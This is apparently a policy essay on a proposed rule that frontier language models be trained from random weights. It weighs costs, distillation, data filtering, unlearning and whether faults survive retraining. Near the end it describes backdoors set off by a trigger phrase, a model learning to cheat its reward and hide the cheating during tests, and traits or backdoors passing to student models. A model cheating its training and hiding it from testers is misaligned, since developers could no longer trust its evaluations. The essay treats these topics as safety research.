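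Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the effect in more than 450 training runs, using base models with 15 million to a billion parameters. They trained some models further on code or mathematics and enlarged others by stacking or width expansion. In every setting they tried, the formula from the work on upcycling fitted the results better than the alternatives, including one of the same form as Barnett's. The longer the base model had been trained, the less each additional token helped in the second stage, and this slowdown was stronger for the enlarged models than for those given only further training.

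In one comparison, Liew and Kato doubled a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters by stacking and compared it with a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The enlarged model was ahead after short training but fell behind after long training. It fell behind even though they counted only the tokens used after stacking and left out those used to train the original model.

The cause is uncertain. Models with longer first stages had larger gradients when training resumed, which suggests that small changes to their weights had large effects. Liew and Kato connect this with the loss of plasticity, and with a 2025 finding by Springer and colleagues that heavily pre-trained language models can be harder to fine-tune.

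Their formula also predicts that, with enough further training, a base model with a long first stage should end up worse than one with a short first stage. Liew and Kato tested this but could not confirm it. In the smallest models the differences were lost in random noise, and in a larger one the lines had not yet crossed. The evidence therefore supports diminishing returns from a longer first stage, but does not show that lengthening it eventually does harm. Both studies come from the same company, SB Intuitions in Tokyo, and independent tests on larger models would make the result more secure.

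Diminishing returns affect a company that improves its previous finished model each year. After ten updates, the model will probably be less capable than one that received the same total compute in a single well-planned run. A developer who splits one long run into five doesn't have this problem, because the split leaves the training itself unchanged.

### What developers do now

Developers of open-weight models often say when they have reused weights. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek took a checkpoint of its DeepSeek-V2 model from before the learning rate had fallen and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens, with 30% replay. The resulting model was much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language. DeepSeek used 20 times as many new tokens as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their main experiment, but there was no retrained model for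 comparison.

Later releases also reuse trained weights. According to the developers, DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) by further training the base model of V3, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5 (2026) by further training the base model of K2. A from-scratch rule would have required both companies to start over, unless it treated each pair of models as one project.

Many people also build on weights that another company has published. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* reports that at the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. Most of these modifications use very little compute, and a rule limited to frontier models would not affect them.

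Companies that keep their weights private disclose less about their training, so outsiders have to infer how they reuse models. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1, its first reasoning model, by further post-training GPT-4o, using less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest part of a mathematics test. Some of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer before it answered. Epoch AI stresses that both o1's starting point and its training compute are uncertain.

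If the guess is right, reusing GPT-4o's weights for o1 saved OpenAI a lot of compute. If post-training took 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, training a new base model of the same size would have raised o1's total from 0.1 to 1.1 times GPT-4o's pre-training compute, an elevenfold increase. The factor would be higher if post-training took a smaller share.

DeepSeek also reused weights when it made R1-Zero, a reasoning model, from its V3 base model. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training V3, so training a new base model as well would have taken about six times as much compute in total. The reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%.

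These factors fall as post-training compute grows. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was at the time growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total training compute. Once a developer uses as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, training a new base model for each release only doubles the compute needed.

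## What retraining from scratch would cost, and who would pay

A from-scratch rule would raise the cost of each model that a developer would otherwise have built on its first model's weights, but not the cost of the first model itself. For a developer that makes six releases from each base model, the rule would multiply spending on final training runs by roughly 1.7 to 5. Final runs are a small part of what frontier developers spend on compute, so the largest could afford this. Smaller companies would find it harder, and most developers would lose time.

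Estimates of training cost can differ tenfold because some cover a single run and others include all the related research. A from-scratch rule would make developers repeat runs, but they would keep what they learned from the research.

### A single run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to about $490 million at a rental price of roughly $2 an hour. The estimate is rough because xAI's public statements about the training are vague. It also covers all of Grok 4's training, so pre-training alone cost less.

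Models below the frontier cost far less to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in its draft agreement, costs around $1 million.

A reasonable guess is that one frontier training run costs half a billion to a billion dollars today. There seems to be no public cost estimate for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Even for some older closed models, Epoch AI had to infer the training compute from benchmark scores. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. As of July 2026, the highest estimate on a chart in Poleg's *The price of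 the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database, was still in the hundreds of millions. The chart leaves out models with no cost estimate, so the true record may be higher.

A second training run should also cost less than developing the original model did. For models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of development costs to hardware, 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. A developer that repeats a run pays again for the chips and electricity, but its staff have already worked out most of the method.

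### Paying for pre-training at every release

Suppose a developer makes six releases from one base model, which costs P to pre-train, and post-training each release costs 0.1P. The total is P + 6 × 0.1P = 1.6P. Under a from-scratch rule, each release needs its own base model, so the total is 6 × 1.1P = 6.6P, about four times as much. If post-training each release costs P instead, the totals are 7P with reuse and 12P under the rule, which is only about 1.7 times as much.

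In general, with n releases and post-training that costs s × P each time,

cost with the rule ÷ cost with reuse = n(1 + s) ÷ (1 + ns)

| Post-training per release | 2 releases | 6 releases | 12 releases | Limit for very many releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01P | 2.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 101 |
| 0.1P | 1.8 | 4.1 | 6.0 | 11 |
| 0.4P | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| P | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |

The penalty grows with the number of releases because a developer that can reuse a pre-trained model pays for pre-training once for all of them. It shrinks as post-training costs rise, because the developer pays those at every release with or without the rule.

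The ratio can make the rule look cheaper than it is. In both examples the developer pays for five additional pre-training runs, which cost 5P however much post-training costs. If each run cost as much as Grok 4, the five would cost about $2.5 billion.

The calculation also assumes that each release starts its post-training afresh from the base model. A developer may instead continue from the previous release, so that post-training accumulates. If each release adds 0.1P, the sixth has had 0.6P of post-training. To give all six models the same training under a from-scratch rule, the developer would pay 6P for pre-training and (0.1 + 0.2 + … + 0.6)P = 2.1P for post-training. The total is 8.1P, about five times the cost with reuse. If each release adds a full P of post-training, the total is 27P under the rule and 7P with reuse, which is still a ratio of 3.9. Expensive post-training therefore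 makes the rule relatively cheap only when each release starts again from the base model.

One base model could plausibly support six releases. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its models improved through post-training alone. More recently, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and by mid-November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* already listed a test of Fable 5.2 alongside GPT-6.2 Astra. These version numbers suggest updates to a shared base model but don't prove it.

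### How much of the compute is post-training

DeepSeek used 0.2% of V3's training chip-hours for post-training (5,000 of 2.788 million). A share that small was normal before reasoning models, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

The clearest measurements since then come from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip-hours for every stage. The base model with 32 billion parameters took 1.12 million hours. Turning it into an ordinary assistant took another 7,128 hours, or 0.6% of the base model's hours, while turning it into a reasoning model took 96,561, or 8.6%. The base figure includes a first round of fine-tuning that both versions share, so these percentages slightly understate the compute used for post-training.

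The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which the reasoning model generated practice answers averaging over 10,000 tokens. Generating them took 87% of the energy used in the model's separate post-training.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted results from small models and found that the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. A 28% share equals 0.39P and gives a cost ratio of 2.5 for six releases. The best share may not keep rising with scale. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model and found that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and that pre-training receives the most compute.

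Some companies may already have gone further. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the base model. The claim is second-hand and concerns a specialised model. Post-training was growing fast in 2025, so the leading developers are probably closer to P than to 0.1P by now, but they don't publish the share.

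Developers would also adapt to the rule. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods allow the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, based on GPT-4.5, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, instead of $200 million and $2 million. At that price, six models built from scratch would cost $132 million, less than the single $200 million pre-training run. These are round numbers from limited data, and the saving varies by task. Still, a rule that made developers pay for pre-training repeatedly would give them a strong reason to choose smaller base models and do more of the work in post-training.

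### The research around the runs

Most research compute never goes into a finished model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs made up 9.6% of about $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

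Development also took most of the compute for Olmo 3, 82% of 8.34 million chip-hours. The Allen Institute made an assistant and a reasoning model from each of two base models. If the rule had required a separate base model for each of the four, the final runs would have taken 2.85 million chip-hours instead of 1.49 million, but the project's total would have risen by only 16%.

That estimate is probably too low, because developers would also have to repeat some experiments. In every post-training stage of Olmo 3, development used more than 91% of the compute, much of it to find settings and data that suited the model. The old settings might work for a new base model made with the same recipe, but a larger or different one would need much new testing.

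Anthropic's spending gives an idea of how much extra cost the largest developers could absorb. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use, but the filing doesn't show how much went to final runs. Compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Five extra runs would add about 6% to that annual figure at Grok 4's price, or 13% at $1 billion each.

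Investors would see lower profits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it would make close to $4 billion a year, and an extra $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year in training could take most of that or more than all of it. But Anthropic would not run out of money. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its cash on hand at $131 billion.

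### Motif's $15 million model

Training from scratch can cost much less than these figures suggest. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, SemiAnalysis, September 2026) describes Motif Technologies, a South Korean startup with fewer than 30 employees, $17 million in funding and 768 Nvidia B200 chips. The article estimates that all the compute for Motif's latest model, Motif 3, including experiments, costs about $15 million at current prices. It calls Motif 3 the best open model from outside China, ahead of the leading open models from Nvidia and the well-funded American startup Thinking Machines.

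The price is believable. At $2 per chip-hour, all the training and development of Olmo 3 would cost about $17 million, not counting the cost of generating synthetic data.

However, Motif 3 is some way behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, and Motif 3 presumably trails by more because it ranks below the best Chinese open models. The gap between open and closed models is wider in cyber capabilities, at six to seven months according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Benchmarks may also overstate Motif 3's abilities. It had the best benchmark results in the South Korean contest but was eliminated after ranking last with both users and expert reviewers. Kan and colleagues distrust those two rankings because the judging was opaque and the user tests weren't blind.

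A company behind the frontier also saves money by learning from the leaders. Denain and Wu point out that it can copy published methods, train on data from stronger models, or pursue an approach it knows has worked for someone else. The $15 million excludes what other companies spent to find those methods, as well as salaries and data. Data can be the larger expense. In the first round of its contest, the South Korean government spent about $45 million on data for the competitors.

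Motif's example therefore suggests that a startup can afford to train a good model from random weights when others have shown how, and might manage it several times. But it provides little evidence about the cost of repeating a run at the frontier, where Grok 4's final training alone cost more than 30 times as much.

### Effects on smaller developers

If the rule applied to every model, it would end most AI work outside the large companies. Small firms and university groups rarely pre-train models. They download an existing one and fine-tune it for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, whereas training from random weights would cost them millions.

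Supporters can reply that the rule would cover only frontier models, which would spare nearly everyone at first. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, so a rule with that threshold would affect a small number of companies. But Epoch AI also projects more than 200 such models by 2030, so a fixed threshold would gradually reach companies it was never meant for.

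The reply also depends on how the rule treats small changes to very large models. When a startup fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the resulting model has had frontier-level training, even though the startup added almost none of it. A rule that counted total compute would forbid the fine-tuning, but one that counted only newly added compute would let large developers build up training in small steps. An exemption for minor modifications would protect most small users, as long as successive modifications were counted together.

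Companies between these groups would have the most to lose. If the report about Composer 1.5 is right, Cursor is one example, because it applied far too much reinforcement learning to an already trained base model for the result to count as a minor modification. If its models fell under the rule, Cursor would have to pay for its own pre-training.

Among companies that do pre-train, the burden would probably be heavier for those trying to catch up. If the rule quadrupled the cost of final runs, OpenAI's bill for research compute in 2024 would have risen by 29%, Z.ai's by 37% and MiniMax's by 68%. The increase is larger for companies that run fewer experiments, because final runs make up more of their spending. The evidence is thin, since it covers only three companies and the estimates are uncertain. Without the Hailuo video models, whose training cost is especially hard to estimate, final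 runs make up about 12% of MiniMax's spending on research compute, similar to Z.ai's share.

So the objection is right that the rule would favour the largest firms, mainly over their nearest competitors. Some of this concentration will happen even without the rule. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that rising costs would soon make frontier training too expensive for all but the best-funded organisations.

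### Energy and chips

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 GWh of electricity and about 750 million litres of water, and caused emissions equivalent to 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Five extra runs of that size would use 1,550 GWh.

1,550 GWh is a lot of electricity for one company's models but a small part of the industry's total. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power draw of AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. At 20 gigawatts, the world's AI chips would use that much electricity in a little over three days.

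Much of this energy use might not be additional. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute, so its chips would be busy with or without the rule. In the short run, retraining would take chips away from customers or experiments, so a developer in this position would mainly lose sales and do research more slowly. Energy use would grow later if the developer bought more chips to replace the compute used for retraining.

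### Delay and slower repairs

DeepSeek pre-trained V3 in just under two months on 2,048 chips, and frontier runs often take longer. The time this takes already affects what developers build. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI made GPT-5 by post-training a smaller model partly because a new, larger pre-training run would have taken several months while its competitors were gaining ground.

A from-scratch rule would add those months to the development of every model, but it would not necessarily make releases less frequent. If pre-training takes three months, a developer with enough chips for two runs at once can still release a model every two months by starting a new run every two months. A company that can handle only one run at a time could release a model every three months at best. Even the richer company would be slower to put discoveries into use, because an improvement to pre-training could not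 reach customers until the next full run was finished.

Safety repairs are more urgent. Developers normally correct a dangerous behaviour with a little more post-training. If the rule treated the corrected model as a new one, the developer would have to either withdraw the flawed model for months or leave it in use while training a replacement from scratch.

Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how much further training a rule could allow for repairs without also allowing major upgrades. All the separate post-training for its larger assistant used 0.6% as many chip-hours as the base model, compared with 8.6% for the reasoning model. A 1% allowance would leave room for most repairs but exclude a new round of reasoning training on that scale. For a base model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, though, 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow for an entire new model.

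People who want AI development to slow down would count most of this delay as a benefit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, wants to halt work towards superintelligence until it can be done safely, so it would have reason to welcome a few more months between models. A binding rule would also remove one of the companies' reasons for not slowing down on their own. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will slow its pace only if the whole industry does.

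On its own, however, the rule is an inefficient way to slow AI development. It delays the richest developers least, because they can overlap their training runs, and it uses extra chips and electricity. A limit on compute would slow every developer and save those resources. It would also make the from-scratch rule cheap, since five extra pre-training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $5 million in total, which any serious developer could afford. Developers would still lose the more capable models they could have built by continuing to train old ones, but supporters of a slowdown intend that loss.

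## What a fresh start removes from a model and what it leaves

Deleting a model's weights removes only what is stored nowhere else. The text the model has written and what its developers learned by building it remain, and both can help in training a new model from random weights. A from-scratch rule therefore slows the build-up of ability from one model to the next but does not stop it.

There is good evidence that a fresh start can also keep particular knowledge out of a model, provided the developer filters the training data. The evidence that it keeps out faults is mixed, because a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits, even from data that seem unrelated to them.

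### Learning from another model's outputs

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher model writes explanations, solutions or whole documents, and the student model trains on them as it would on any other text. Developers call this text synthetic data.

Another form uses the teacher's probabilities. In ordinary pre-training, a model sees only which token actually came next. If a text reads "She poured the tea into the" and continues with "cup", the model learns to favour "cup". A teacher might give "cup" a probability of 60%, "mug" 20% and "car" almost nothing. A student that learns to match these numbers finds out from a single sentence that "mug" would also have been reasonable. Developers usually mix the two kinds of lesson:

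loss = (1 − α) × (error on the real next token) + α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1. At 0 the teacher has no influence, and at 1 the student learns only from the teacher.

Distillation and training on synthetic data are both common. Epoch AI reports that Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Generating synthetic data with GPT-4o took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI considers an extreme case.

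The student can differ from the teacher in size and layout. Neither method copies weights, so only a clean-data rule forbids them.

### How much ability passes to the student

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed, students that learned from its probabilities at first beat ordinary models of the same size, but the ordinary models always caught up given enough compute. Catching up took more compute when the students were larger.

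The result changed when Busbridge and colleagues included the teacher's own training in the compute budget. A developer who wanted one good model and had no teacher then always did better by using the whole budget for ordinary training. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) similarly found that the teacher adds a nearly fixed amount of energy use, which is worthwhile only if several students or experiments reuse the teacher's outputs. Distillation, like inheriting weights, is therefore attractive under a compute limit because it lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody has already used and that the limit may not count.

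Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, measured the benefit of distillation for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, using 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. The best teacher for ordinary benchmarks was the same size as the student but had six times as much training data. It raised the student's average accuracy by 4.3% relative to the 40.1% the student reached without a teacher, which is a gain of less than two percentage points.

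Lu and Liu also trained models of the same size on more data without a teacher, so the gain from a teacher can be expressed as compute. Judging by those models, the best teachers helped the student about as much as training it on 1.4 to 1.7 times as much ordinary data, depending on the measure. The teacher with six times the student's training compute passed on only a small part of its advantage.

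A stronger teacher can even help a student less. One teacher with 8 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, had used about 28 times as much compute as the student but improved the student's benchmark accuracy by only 2.8%. Busbridge and colleagues found the same effect, called the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, it becomes harder for the student to imitate, and the student eventually stops benefiting.

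These experiments cover pre-training, where the student also has plenty of ordinary text. Distillation can matter more in post-training, because good worked examples are harder to find. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) reports that the teacher helped less as training data became more plentiful. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model through distillation or related methods. Together, these findings suggest a wide range for the saving, from roughly 1.4 to 10 times, and none of the evidence comes from frontier models.

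### A large teacher and a small student

Suppose a law caps new training at 10²⁴ FLOP and requires random starting weights. A company still has an older model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wants to train a 50-billion-parameter student on 3 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the teacher has 400 billion parameters and every one of them works on every token, a single pass takes about 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) = 8 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Calculating its probabilities for all the student's training data would take

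(8 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is almost three times the student's training compute. It would exceed the limit if the law counted it, but a law that covers only training might not count it, because the teacher is being run, not trained.

The company can use less compute by having the teacher generate 20 billion tokens of worked solutions in mathematics, programming and science, and including them in the student's 3 trillion training tokens. Generating them takes about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 2% of the student's training compute. Even if the law counts this compute, the total stays below the limit.

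The student model complies with a weights-only rule because it learns from the teacher's outputs without inheriting any of the teacher's weights. Dalrymple's proposal would also count the teacher's compute, because those outputs are far more recent than September 2021 and so put the student outside his safe harbour.

If distillation multiplies the student's effective compute by 1.4, the student would be comparable to a model trained with about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it multiplies it by ten, the figure is 9 × 10²⁴. Either way, the student is more capable than the limit is meant to allow, but it falls short of the teacher by a factor of between 5 and 40 in equivalent compute. The from-scratch rule would still have achieved something, because without it the company could have continued training the old model and kept all of its ability.

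This depends on the old model remaining available. If governments also withdrew every model above the limit, the best teacher would have no more training than the student. Such a teacher still helps a little. In Lu and Liu's experiment with two models that differed only in their random seed, learning from the first improved the second's benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. A developer could repeat this with a third and fourth model, although the experiment covers only one generation and the gains would probably shrink.

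### What a ban on model-written data would cost

A clean-data rule would close this route, but it would be much harder to meet than a weights-only rule. Although developers can buy more chips to repeat a training run, there is no recent version of the web without model-written text for them to buy.

Developers could not reliably filter out machine-written text, because detection software would discard some human writing and miss some machine writing.

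A cut-off date like Dalrymple's is simpler, but it excludes all later human writing, including research papers and program code. Search tools could make up for some of this by giving the finished model recent documents, but a model that has to look up every recent programming library will be slower and less fluent than one trained on thousands of examples. There is probably enough text from before the cut-off to train a student model on 3 trillion tokens, but a frontier run might have to repeat its data many times.

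Post-training would also change, because companies use other models to write example conversations, score answers and build practice tasks, and people would have to take over this work at much greater cost. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers would be affected less, since a program can test whether code runs or a number is right. But the model trains on its own attempts, which are also model-written text, so the rule would need an exception for the outputs of the model in training. A company could also build a reward model from the project's own base model and human ratings.

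The burden would fall mostly on companies that are behind, since only they have a stronger model to learn from. This would add to the advantage that a from-scratch rule already gives the largest firms.

A narrower ban could forbid only deliberate use, meaning data that a developer generates with another model or collects because another model wrote it. Ordinary web pages would remain legal. The ban would exclude the teacher's probabilities, which are the most informative kind of output, and most collections of synthetic solutions. But somebody could get around it by posting millions of model-written solutions online for the developer to gather later as ordinary web pages. The narrow ban still seems more realistic for commercial models. A strict cut-off is better suited to a voluntary safe harbour than to a general prohibition.

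### Better methods need no old weights

Even with perfectly clean data, a later model can match an earlier one with less compute, because researchers keep finding better ways to train. A from-scratch rule doesn't remove these discoveries, which remain in papers, code and people's memories.

In the example, the teacher used about 56 times as much compute as the student. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP with no teacher and no inherited weights could match the teacher in the example after about 3.7 years. If efficiency doubles every nine months instead, this would take about 4.3 years.

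Both rates predate the models of 2026, and the current rate could be faster or slower. In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported matching a version of GPT-3 with one-twentieth of its compute, which implies an improvement of only about 1.6 times a year since 2020. At that pace the student would need around eight years. But they compared only one modest research model with one old model, and leading companies have probably improved faster.

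Some of the measured progress also comes from better data, which developers increasingly use existing models to select or write. A clean-data rule would slow progress from better data but would not affect improvements to network design and training procedures.

The usual answer is to adjust the compute limit over time, which Heim and Koessler discuss and Dalrymple's proposal allows. Requiring a fresh start every time doesn't reduce the need to adjust the limit.

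### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer might want a model that is good at biology in general but has little information that would help someone make a biological weapon. The obvious method is to leave the relevant texts out of the training data. This works fully only if the model is trained from scratch, because a model already trained on those texts keeps what it learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. That took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per model by the formula 6ND, far less than frontier models use.

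Their filter had two stages:

1. A list of technical terms, which another language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, picked out suspicious documents. Any document with fewer than two of the terms passed immediately, and over 90% did.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones to remove.

The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every suspicious document, about 8% of the pre-training data.

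O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that relates to weapons but is not dangerous in itself. Such tests can be misleading, since always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options side by side. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

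In a more demanding test, O'Brien and colleagues tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training on harmless Wikipedia articles undid it.

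The attack took little compute in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect the texts. Creating the research dataset and its questions cost more than $200,000, and really dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered training data by single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering lowered medical exam scores to roughly the level of guessing, with no noticeable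 loss in other subjects.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models would be expected to learn more from the text a filter misses. Nobody has shown that the trend continues to frontier models. A much more capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer a question when given a passage containing the answer. This ability helps a model trained on old text read recent documents, but it also lets a model with a search engine look up what its developer left out. Circuit breaking helped against this, and combining it with filtering worked best. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

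Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic. They suggest this is because a model needs precise information to answer a virology question but no special knowledge to be rude.

These results support a fresh start, but only a weak version of the rule. A new model trained on the same data will learn the same things, so starting from random weights keeps dangerous knowledge out only if the data is also filtered. Once a developer has a model without that knowledge, it can keep training the model on filtered data without bringing the knowledge back. A law aimed at dangerous knowledge would therefore need to require filtering and one fresh start, with another whenever regulators added a subject to the list, but it would not need to forbid all reuse.

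A strict clean-data rule could even prohibit this kind of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used one language model to write the list of terms and another to judge the documents, so a law that counts data selected by an earlier model as data from that model would forbid their filter.

### Removing knowledge after training

If developers could reliably erase knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, they would not need a fresh start. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why unlearning is difficult. The experiment is also the most direct test of what random weights contribute.

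Researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean. They trained a second model on English only to show what perfect removal would look like. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text. The first student started from the bilingual model's weights and the second from random weights.

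Both students behaved almost exactly like the English-only model. Lee and colleagues then trained each on Korean for 500 steps. The student that had started from the bilingual weights recovered its Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights learned as slowly as the model that had never seen the language. A similar experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

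Both students had the same teacher and training data, so the difference must come from their starting weights. A model can have abilities that its behaviour doesn't show, and further training to change that behaviour may not remove them. A regulator who tests only behaviour could miss them.

Lee and colleagues turned this into a practical method. They first suppressed unwanted abilities in the old model, then trained a randomly initialised student on its outputs. The student learned the abilities that the old model still showed but few of the suppressed ones. Distillation looks better here than in the earlier example, where it was used to evade a limit. The method would comply with a whole-model rule but not with a clean-data rule.

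A full restart may not even be necessary. Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the old model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random noise

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model the noise replaces, and β sets the strength of the noise. At the strongest setting, the student was as hard to retrain as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. Training it took 60–80% as much compute, and the developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data. A from-scratch rule would forbid this method because the student's starting weights still depend on a trained model. But the experiments used models with around 100 million parameters and fairly clean divisions between subjects, so writing an exception into law on this basis would be premature.

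### Faults that survive further training

The same reasoning applies to planted behaviours. An attacker or a careless developer might train a model to act normally except when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Later training corrects the mistakes that come up during it. If the phrase never appears, nothing pushes the model to change its response, and the behaviour can pass from one version to the next along with the weights.

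A fault can also arise without anyone intending it. During reinforcement learning, a model might learn to cheat in a way that earns high scores, then learn to hide the cheating during testing. Each later version that starts from its weights could inherit the habit, and the developer would not know which stage of training had introduced it.

Starting from random weights breaks this chain, at least for the weights. If the fault came from poisoned data or a flawed scoring system and the developer reuses it, the fault will probably return. A fresh start is most useful when something went wrong in one particular run and the developer has since fixed the cause, or when nobody can find the cause and the old weights are no longer trustworthy.

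### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Faults can also pass to the new model if the developer has the old one teach it. Some of this transfer is unsurprising. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student model will inherit its teacher's biases even if the text it trains on is unbiased. Subliminal learning is stranger, because a trait passes from teacher to student through data that seem unrelated to it.

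*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives an example. A researcher tells a teacher model that its favourite colour is emerald and has it write sequences of numbers. A student model trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction, and often becomes more likely to answer emerald or a related colour when asked for its favourite.

Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found it when teacher and student came from the same base model, but did not find it between models that had started separately. They explain that giving the teacher a preference moves its weights in some direction. Learning to imitate almost any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights partly in the same direction if the student started from the same weights, but need not do so if it started from different ones.

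This would be a strong argument for fresh weights, since the problem goes beyond colours. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), other studies have passed on some capabilities and planted backdoors in this way.

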